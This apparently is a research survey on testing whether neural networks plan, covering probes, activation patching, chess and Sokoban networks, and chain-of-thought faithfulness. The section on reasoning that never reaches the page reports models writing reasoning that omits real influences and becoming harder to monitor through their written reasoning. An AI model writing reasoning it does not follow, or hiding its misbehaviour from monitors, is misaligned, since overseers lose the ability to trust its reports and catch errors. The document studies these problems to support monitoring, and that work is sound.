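Filler dots placed before the question did not help. A model reads from left to right, so its computation on those dots was over before it reached the question and could not have been about it. This control rules out a longer prompt helping by itself. The gains are evidence of hidden computation, but not of planning, because adding two facts does not require considering the future. Serial calculation can therefore pass the thinking-time test without planning.

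### Thinking without tokens

A network can also think by feeding its own activations back in as input. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) compared this latent reasoning with other ways of using time. They trained five versions of one small network on puzzles made of statements such as "A is B". Each question gives a starting term and two candidates, and the network has to pick the candidate that the starting term leads to through a chain of statements.

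The experiment compared five versions of the network. The first answered immediately, the second wrote out the chain before answering, and the third received six pause tokens, which work like dots. The other two fed their activations back in over six thinking steps. The stricter of these, the bottleneck network, could not access the puzzle again when it answered. All five were trained on chains of three to six links and then tested on chains of seven to twelve.

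Four of the five networks did well on the shorter chains, and the one that answered at once did somewhat worse. On the longer chains, both latent networks did best and the network that wrote out its reasoning did worst. Cheng and Zhang had tried to remove superficial cues from the puzzles, but one remained: the correct candidate tended to have fewer links pointing to it. When they moved links to reverse this cue without changing the correct chain, accuracy changed a lot for the network that answered at once and the one with pause tokens. The written-reasoning network had learned to write proofs step by step, but it relied on a similar cue to choose the first link, and therefore the direction of the proof.

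The latent networks depended much less on these cues. To find out what the bottleneck network computed, Cheng and Zhang used activation patching. They took pairs of puzzles that differed only in a swap of two links, which reversed the correct answer, and copied the activations of one thinking step from one puzzle to the other. Copying an early step could reverse the network's answer if the swap was near the start of the chain, but only later steps had this effect if the swap was further along. With eight links and a swap at the fourth, copying made the other answer up to 69.9 percentage points more common. The network seems to keep a record of the terms it can reach and extend it as it goes.

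Yet the ordinary thinking-time test would not have revealed this, because the bottleneck network was about as accurate with five or seven thinking steps as with six. That is probably because one step can cover more than one link. Small changes in thinking time may therefore not change the result, even when the network depends on a step-by-step process. The links in this process are facts rather than actions, so it isn't planning as it stands. The same method could find a route through a maze if each link were a move.

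### Less effort on the hardest puzzles

A language model that writes out its reasoning usually determines the length of that reasoning itself. We would expect a planner to reason for longer on problems that need longer plans. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that models did this on puzzles only up to a certain difficulty. Beyond that, the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, and their accuracy fell to zero.

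The Apple researchers used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two were Blocksworld and a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size.

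On easy puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than versions of the same models that didn't, and sometimes did worse. On medium puzzles, the reasoning helped. The models that reasoned did better even when the researchers let the other versions use the same total number of tokens on repeated attempts and counted a success if any attempt was right, so the benefit didn't come just from having more chances to guess.

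At the largest sizes, both versions failed. Near the point of collapse, the models began to cut their reasoning short, well before they reached the token limit. Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at roughly the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took the falling effort as a sign of a basic limit on how these models use thinking time.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests themselves caused much of the failure. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers included such puzzles and scored every answer as wrong. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle, or to spend more and more time on it, doesn't show that a model is bad at planning.

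With the Tower of Hanoi, the problem is instead the length of the answer. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the token limit. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

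The token limit can't explain the whole collapse. Most models failed before they reached nine disks, and the answer for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop too early because they misjudge their own limits, though he acknowledges that he ran few trials. Small slips could also explain some of the failures. If a model writes each token correctly 99.9% of the time and never fixes a mistake, it will solve five disks about 73% of the time but eight disks only about 8% of the time, even though its error rate per token stays the same. Such slips would not explain why models think less on the harder puzzles.

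Both sides' Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence about planning. A fixed rule gives every move, and the first depends only on whether the number of disks is odd or even. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is a standard exercise, so a model could have learned the program in training. If a model fails even when given the algorithm, it has trouble carrying out a long list of moves rather than finding them.

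The small River Crossing puzzles are more informative because a token limit can't explain failure on them. The puzzle with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, producing only about four correct moves, though it solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If so, its success at Hanoi depended more on recall than on a general ability to plan. Models have improved greatly since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves much larger Blocksworld problems, so the collapse was not a fixed limit on written reasoning.

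A better test of whether more thinking time helps would use only solvable puzzles with short answers and a first move that no simple rule gives, such as the star graph.

### Does the written plan do the work?

A model may write a sensible plan and then act for other reasons. To test whether the plan matters, researchers change the text before the model answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study of Claude models in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models in that study could still reach the right answer after the reasoning was cut short or an error was inserted.

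Suppose that a model has written a plan for a delivery route and is about to name the first stop. Three explanations of its choice make different predictions:

| Change to the written plan | The plan guides the choice | Only the extra computation matters | The model had already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Cut most of it | Choice often changes | Choice often gets worse | Same choice |
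| Replace it with as many dots | Choice often changes | Same choice | Same choice |
| Replace it with a plan for another route | Follows the new route | Same choice | Same choice |

The last change is the most useful because it lets us predict which new choice the model will make, not just that the choice will be worse. But a capable model might reject the new route because it is longer. It would then seem to have ignored the plan when it had actually checked it. Inserted mistakes have the same problem. If a model gives the right answer after we change a sum from 42 to 43, it may have corrected the sum or never used it. We can avoid this by choosing problems with two equally good routes. If the model wrote one route but follows the other after we swap them, it is using the text.

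Editing the written reasoning also can't show where the plan came from. In Cheng and Zhang's study, the network that wrote out its reasoning depended on the first link it wrote, but it had chosen that link by a shortcut.

Researchers can also test for influences that the model's written reasoning leaves out. They add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and compare the model's responses with and without it. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models could justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt without mentioning those cues. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length.

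*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives contradictory answers to a question and its reverse. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did this less, but they were not entirely faithful. An earlier comparison described in *Lie to Me* also found reasoning models much more faithful than others, though it tested only one type of hint on one set of multiple-choice questions.

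If a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced it, that is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem. Someone who takes the canal route because a friend lives there may tell you only that it is shorter. Her stated reason is false, but she still has a route in mind and follows it. A model's plan may also guide its actions even if the text doesn't reveal why it chose that plan. To judge whether the model plans, we mainly need to know whether its actions change when the plan does.

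### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Edits to a model's written reasoning are less informative when the model can choose correctly without it. If we delete the reasoning and the model still makes the right choice, it may have used a shortcut or planned in its activations. Before drawing any conclusion from an edit, the tester has to measure how well the model does on the same problems with no written reasoning.

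Models are becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how training affects this ability and how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) could do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

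draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that better prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading lab to publish how the two are related in its own models. For someone testing a claim about planning, greater control over the text matters as well. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could write a plan that it isn't following, so an unedited plan becomes weaker evidence even when it matches what the model does.

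GPT-6 Astra may already need a different test, because its reported looped design lets it think without producing text. Counting its words would underestimate how long it had thought. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's own evaluations found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. But a looped model reuses the same layers, which is how Guez and colleagues could give a Sokoban network ten more steps without changing the board. If a developer can vary the number of passes in a model like Astra, it could run the same experiment on problems that need plans of different lengths.

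## Finding a plan in the activations and changing it

If a network plans, some of its activations should carry information about what it will do later. Researchers can train a probe to read that information, and they can change the activations to see whether the network then acts differently. Reading the information is much easier than changing it, and many claims that language models plan are based only on reading it.

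### What probes have read about future text

When the language model GPT-J-6B reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", it continues with "New" and then "York". Its activations at "in" have to lead to "New", but they may also encode "York". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this by copying the activations at one token into a second run of the model, on a different text that had been tuned to bring out whatever those activations encoded. This recovered the token after next about 48% of the time. When the second run predicted that token, it had already seen the one before, so it had "New" to help it produce "York". But a baseline that guessed each token from the one before was right only 20% of the time.

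The method worked best where the text was most predictable. Pal and colleagues correctly predicted the token after the next one 95% of the time when the model was over 90% confident of its next token, but only 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead, reading the activations at the end of a prompt before the model had written anything. Their probes predicted how long the answer would be, how many steps a maths solution would take, which animal a story would introduce, and which option the model would pick after explaining its reasons. Probes trained on one set of prompts still did better than chance on another. The probes also predicted an answer's length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but leave open whether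 the encoded information influences what the model writes.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover whole paragraphs from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's activations at the break before each paragraph. They either copied the activations into a run with no other context or trained a decoder to turn them into text. They scored the result by its similarity to the model's original paragraph.

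| What the reconstruction had to work with | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations at the break, copied into an empty run | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations at the break, read by a trained decoder | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

So the activations at the break were about as informative as five tokens of the next paragraph. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations at its start, they recovered little beyond its general subject. In another model, Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the next paragraph could barely be read from the activations until the break. If these activations contain a plan, the model forms it just before starting the paragraph.

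*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that activations are informative further ahead in some tasks than in others. It also reports traces of options a model did not take. In a path-finding task with more than one correct continuation, one model's activations held 7.6 times as much information about a correct continuation it had not chosen as about an unrelated decoy. With longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. These traces might be a sign that the model weighed alternatives, but a model that had merely taken in the problem would also hold more information about correct continuations than about a decoy, because the problem determines which continuations are correct.

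### Why a readable future is not a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues deliberately use a weak definition that counts a model as planning at some scale if upcoming content at that scale can be read in advance. The model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 meets this definition, although its later numbers can be read in advance only because the earlier ones determine them.

Less trivial cases have the same problem. One of Dong and colleagues' prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem. Anyone can guess, without knowing anything about the model, that the answer will run to several sentences. A probe could learn to recognise broad questions from the activations and predict long answers to them, even if the model had encoded nothing about length.

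Probes can also detect information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen checked whether this was true of the story animals. They first repeated the probing experiment, and their probes did about as well as the original ones on the Llama model that Dong and colleagues had also used. Then they paired prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox and a rabbit. They replaced every activation at the last token of the fox prompt with the corresponding activation from the rabbit prompt and let the model continue.

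If the model had already chosen its animal and stored the choice at that token, it should now have written about a rabbit. In every model tested, this happened less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The words leading up to the animal weren't specific to it either. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

This is good evidence that what the probe read was not a plan the model went on to follow. The model could still have had a plan elsewhere, because it could read the rest of the original prompt and might have stored a choice there. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, since the network may encode its plan in a form the probe can't read. For example, a probe built to recover complete chess positions would miss a plan to attack on the king's side.

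### Controls for a probe

The most basic control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If a probe trained only on the words of the prompt predicts the answer's length as well as one trained on the model's activations, the activations have added nothing to the prediction.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, went further and chose a target that their probe could not read from the input. They gave a network random numbers x and searched its activations for sin(10x) with a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations. As x increases, sin(10x) swings up and down so fast that its correlation with x is practically zero (below 10⁻²⁰). If a linear probe finds sin(10x) in the activations, the network must have calculated it.

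It is also useful to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. That copy's activations still contain much of the input in scrambled form, and a flexible probe may learn to unscramble it. Only the difference in the probe's accuracy between the trained and untrained copies is evidence of something the network learned.

For language models, the tester should also try the probe on ordinary text, to find out how much about later tokens can generally be read from the activations. Ma and Rui did this before they probed for rhymes. On general text, their probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token was. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the break did far better. So these models don't routinely encode the token eight places ahead.

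However, that control still leaves an easy cue, because if the first line ends in "fright", "night" is a reasonable guess for the end of the second. Ma and Rui point out that the activations at the line break may have picked up information about "fright" that later computation doesn't use. A probe given only the word "fright" would show how much of the result this cue explains.

### Stored for later, or useful by accident

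A network may use its earlier activations later on without having prepared them for that purpose. In a transformer, the computation at each token can draw on the activations at all earlier tokens, so during training a wrong prediction late in a text also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens. The network can therefore learn to work something out early because it will help later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Alternatively, the network may work something out purely to predict the next token, and the result may happen to help at later tokens too. They call such information breadcrumbs.

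To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained "myopic" networks, in which errors on later tokens were not used to adjust the computation at earlier tokens. A myopic network can leave breadcrumbs but cannot learn pre-caching, so the more an ordinary network outperforms a myopic one, the more pre-caching must be helping it.

The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each step, the network received a random number x and a flag. It had to repeat x if the flag was off, and add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers if the flag was on. Working out ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better if it calculates each one when its number arrives, even though the current step doesn't use the result.

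The ordinary network learned to do this. When the flag was always on, its error was 0.007, while the myopic network's was 1.26, the same as if it had answered zero every time. Even when the flag was on in only 1% of steps, the ordinary network calculated the sines, although about nine in ten of them would never be needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

The results on real text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, and measured their error in predicting the next token. The ordinary version had an error of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a version that could not use earlier activations at all 5.33. Access to earlier activations therefore reduced the error by 2.05, and the myopic version achieved 94% of that reduction, so nearly all the benefit came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, but the largest they tried had 2.8 billion parameters,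 so the experiment is weak evidence about the much larger models in use now.

Pre-caching is not the same as planning. The stored sines are intermediate results computed before they are needed, not future actions or predicted outcomes. Conversely, a plan can consist of breadcrumbs, without pre-caching. A model that represents "accountant" early enough to choose "an" is using that representation for its very next token, so even a myopic network could learn to form it.

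### Patching a future move in a chess network

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a network uses what it encodes about the future. The chess network Leela suits this well because researchers know from a puzzle's solution which future moves to look for. Jenner and colleagues studied it with the engine's search program switched off. Leela has 15 layers, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

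Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough to solve those. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong, because they would not have known which line to look for in its activations. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

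In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight doesn't land there.

Activation patching needs a second board to copy activations from. Jenner and colleagues made many small random changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so the two boards differed in a detail that had little effect on simpler heuristics.

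They replaced the activations at one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered them by 1.88 on average. If the right move had a probability of 50% beforehand, its odds were 1 to 1, and the patch changes them as follows:

odds after patching = 1 × e^(−1.88) = 0.153

probability after patching = 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) = 0.13

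The probability falls from 50% to 13%. A move that started at 90% would fall to 58%.

For comparison, they also patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square they had altered and the one where the first move lands. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. Picking the strongest of 61 squares each time favours the rival explanation, but patching the third move's square still had a much larger effect.

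The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the altered square, in the middle layers it was the third move's square, and in the last layers it was the first move's square. We would expect this if the network works out a later move and then uses it to choose the current one.

### How the information gets back to the first move

Transformers pass information between positions through attention heads. One head, which Jenner and colleagues label L12H12, often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When they set the number that controls this connection to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, cutting the connection from the third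 move to the first lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism.

Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. In the example, a "rook head" connects h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 could reach. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would land on the third move's square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

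This may be the most telling of their results. No rook stands on h4 yet, so the squares a rook could attack from there would be of little use in a shortcut based on the present board. Such a shortcut could still make h4 itself important, perhaps because it is a weak point near the king.

They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of Leela. All the puzzles had a single best line that Leela had solved, so the probe's accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

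Together, these experiments are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles. Leela encodes a future move, and that encoding affects its choice of current move. The encoding can't directly cause the future move, because Leela keeps no activations between turns and evaluates each position from scratch. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test for search. Their puzzles are also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

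### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could read the seventh move's square only slightly better than in an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect in puzzles where the opponent had just captured the piece that the solver moved and the solver then moved to a new square, but a very small effect in puzzles where the solver captured a piece on the square where that piece had just landed.

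The third move showed the same pattern, and L12H12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third. Leela seems to have learned one procedure that it can apply at different distances, rather than a separate shortcut for each. But the procedure seems to work only for certain sequences of captures, and some of its parts respond mainly when checkmate is near. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

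Cruz also looked for alternative lines in 609 puzzles where Leela gave two good first moves a probability of about 50% each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. So the network had encoded something about how both lines would continue, and both continuations affected its choice.

This is the best evidence so far that Leela compares alternatives, but it does not show that Leela compares their outcomes. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one line raises that of the other. A better test would change only how well one line ends, for example by turning a win into a draw, and check whether Leela's move probabilities change to match.

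### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Leela can also find a winning move by looking ahead and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, researchers fed Leela's activations after each layer directly to the part of the network that scores moves, which showed the move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in some middle or late layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them.

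A middle layer might sometimes find the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. They found the look-ahead mechanism working there too. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, cutting the same connection in L12H12 made the right move less likely, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

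The right move was a check in 77% of forgotten puzzles, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Yet when the researchers gave the network the positions that followed each move, the part that estimates winning chances rated the right move higher than Leela's in 97% of cases.

They suspected that the last layers favoured safe play too strongly. To test this, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, Leela with steering solved 519 that it had failed without steering, and failed 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

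Some of this gain doesn't come from recovering lost solutions. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so a push towards bold moves should help even a network that hasn't looked ahead. Among the ordinary puzzles, steering also solved 34% of those for which the right move had never ranked first in any layer, compared with 62% of the forgotten ones. The difference suggests that there were lost solutions to recover, although the puzzles that Leela never solved may simply be harder.

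The training procedure would not have encouraged these mistakes. Leela learned to copy the results of a search program, and when the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. The preference for safety probably helps Leela in most games and carries over to positions where the safe move is wrong.

A network can therefore have a working look-ahead mechanism that doesn't determine its behavior. Researchers who find one still have to measure how often it overrides the network's habitual responses.

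### How interventions mislead

An intervention can change a network's behaviour just by damaging it. Most legal moves in a chess puzzle are wrong, so almost any damage to Leela will make the right move less likely. Jenner and colleagues dealt with this by doing similar damage to other squares and heads, which had much less effect. Stronger steering makes this problem more likely. Steering hard enough in any direction will change what a language model writes, perhaps into nonsense, so testers should also steer equally hard in random directions and check that the model still works normally.

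An intervention that improves a network's performance is more convincing than one that harms it, because arbitrary changes can harm a network but rarely improve it. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests of "a" and "an", ablating randomly chosen components sometimes made the models worse. Strengthening the representation of the coming noun made them better, but strengthening random components did not.

Backup pathways cause the opposite error. Suppose two heads each carry the third move back to the first move's square, and either is enough. A tester who removes them one at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters. Ma and Rui found a similar problem in Gemma-3-27B, the one model whose rhymes they could redirect at the line break. Replacing the output of any single attention head there had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing three at once. Replacing five switched the rhyme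 46% of the time, not far below the 63% from replacing all the activations at the break in the best layer. So a lack of effect from ablating one component is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information that component carries.

Finally, an intervention may affect only the last step before the output. In Leela's last layers, patching the square where the first move lands has a large effect, but only because the network calculates the move's score from that square. A network that never looked ahead would show the same effect. Similarly, steering a language model towards "accountant" may only make it write that word when a noun comes next.

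Hanna and Ameisen tested for this by strengthening the representation of the coming noun while holding the model's other components fixed, so that it could only affect the output directly. The effect on the choice between "a" and "an" became much weaker, and the intervention now worsened the choice as often as it improved it. The representation therefore seems to work mainly through other components that prepare the article, as we would expect if it shapes the words before the noun.

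Researchers can avoid the problem by changing a plan several steps before it ends and checking whether the steps in between also change. This test doesn't work on Leela because it starts from scratch at every move. The Sokoban networks carry their activations from one move to the next, so researchers can replace a planned route and watch where the player goes.

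## Worked case: a network that plays Sokoban

The tests by Guez and colleagues did not show what their Sokoban network, DRC(3,3), computes before the player pushes a box. Two groups have since trained their own copies of the network and examined the activations. Their experiments provide evidence on all four claims about planning, but the groups reached different conclusions about the last one, that the network compares alternatives by their predicted outcomes.

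### Reading routes from the activations

Bush and colleagues began by guessing that the network would plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares beside it, and each layer of the network holds a grid of activations that matches the board. They then picked two things that the network might encode about each square. The first was whether the player would step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction. The second was whether the player would push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

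The correct values depend on how the network goes on to play. Bush and colleagues let it play 3,000 levels, recorded what happened on every square, and trained probes to predict this from the network's earlier activations. Their main probe used only one layer's 32 activations for the square in question. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board.

The probes that read activations did far better than those that read the board. When the probes could also see the eight neighbouring squares, the board probes improved considerably, while the activation probes barely changed. So the network keeps its information about a square's future at that square. A probe this small can't trace a route by itself, so the network must have done most of the tracing. This is good evidence for the weakest claim, that the network encodes future actions.

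If we draw the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes have a missing or wrong arrow, which the network nearly always corrects within the next few moves.

### Routes that grow while the player waits

Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. The network runs three rounds of computation per step, so this gave it 15 extra rounds in each level. Over those rounds, the routes decoded by the probes predicted the player's later actions increasingly well. Guez and colleagues had shown that a pause improves the network's play, and this result shows that a pause also improves the plan.

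In another set of levels, the right first move depended on distant squares. One box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target immediately earned a point, but it sealed the corridor and lost the level. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long. It needed two extra steps to reach that rate when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A rule based only on the squares around the mouth of the corridor would give the same move at every corridor length, regardless of the number of extra steps.

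The probes showed that in the longest corridors, the network used the time to revise its plan. At first, the player's planned path ran straight into the nearby box. Then the path to the far box grew backwards along the corridor. Once that path reached the corridor's mouth, the plan changed so that the player pushed the nearby box out of the way.

The network can also revise a route partway through a level. Bush and colleagues give five examples in which they added a wall across a planned route, and the network found another way each time. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suspect that the network sometimes treats a route as complete and stops searching for a better one. They picked these examples as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often the network revises its plans.

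### Sending the player the long way round

To test whether the routes affect play, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or long route. The network normally takes the short option.

A trained probe gives a direction in the activations for each of its five answers. At every step, the researchers added the direction for "never" at the squares of the short route. They also added the direction for a move, such as "down", at the start of the long route until the player had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

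| Layer edited | Player's path, probe's directions | Player's path, random directions | Box's route, probe's directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the player's path succeeded more often, but the edits to the box's route in the last layer are better evidence. For the box's route, the probe's directions worked about 20 times as often as random ones, compared with about three and a half times for the player's path. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short path can drive the player off it. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for the player's path than for the box's route, so much of the success with the player's path probably came from blocking the short path.

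In another experiment, Bush and colleagues improved the network's play by editing its activations. They built 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without extra thinking time. They edited the activations at the corridor's entrance to encode the player stepping in, but didn't edit the plan for the box beside it. The edit was highly successful in the second layer. The player can't usefully enter the corridor until it has pushed the box aside, so editing a later step changed an earlier one. This supports the claim that the plan shapes the steps in between, and the improvement is hard to explain as damage to the network.

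### Why harder levels resisted the edits

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most handmade levels like these don't require long plans. They tested their own copy of the network on a standard set of hard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They then edited the plan at a single square and checked whether the next move there matched the edit. Their edits were also more precise, adding just enough of a direction to change the probe's output and cancelling the competing outputs. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases, which is strong evidence that the box plan causes moves even on difficult levels. Edits to the player's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases.

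That is far below the 98.8% on the handmade levels, but the two experiments required different things of the network. The handmade levels always had a second route that also solved the level, whereas on a hard level, a different step at some square usually doesn't help solve it. Bush and colleagues also blocked the whole short route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square, so the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan, and they suggest that this contradiction caused some of the failures. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

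Edits that change only the player's direction may also fail because of how the network plans. It mostly works out where the boxes should go and then derives the player's steps, since the player has to stand behind a box to push it. In the next round, it can therefore restore the old direction from the unchanged box plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that box edits tended to fail when the new move would obviously lose the level. To allow for this, they tried all three alternative directions at each square and counted a success if any worked. Success rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. But if each attempt on a box independently had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of the time. For the player, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.929³ = 20%. The higher scores are therefore about what we would expect from the extra attempts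 alone, and don't show that the network was avoiding lost positions.

### Pacing before the first push

Giving Taufeeque and colleagues' network six extra thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with these steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing a greedy push before the network has finished its plan.

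The network often gets extra time on its own by moving the player in a loop that touches no boxes and ends where it started. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the group's plain-language account, describes a level that begins with the player pacing as if "buying time". When the researchers gave the network thinking steps first, the player took a more direct path to the solution.

Each step in this version of the game carries a penalty of 0.1 points, so pacing in a loop of four steps loses 0.4. Solving the level earns 10 points. Ignoring the other rewards, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a solution by more than 4 percentage points. Training could therefore have encouraged pacing, but a network with a poor plan might also wander in circles by accident.

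Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 loops, most of which started in the first five steps of a level. On the hard levels, they compared steps inside loops with steps at the same point in other levels. They scored the box plan by F1, which is out of 100 and falls when the probe misses moves or predicts moves that never happen.

| | Steps in loops | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
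| Improvement in F1 per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the planned routes per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

This fits the idea that the network moves in loops when it needs a better plan, but a worse plan also has more room to improve. Changing the network's thinking time gave better evidence. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a pause of the same length, the player followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so pausing usually helped as much as looping.

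The researchers also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the network stood still, but the total number of steps it spent looping or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some loops are probably accidental, but the network seems to use most of them to get more computation.

### How routes grow and compete

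Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had seen it drop one route for another, but had not found several plans in the activations at the same time. They also couldn't train a probe to read a value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

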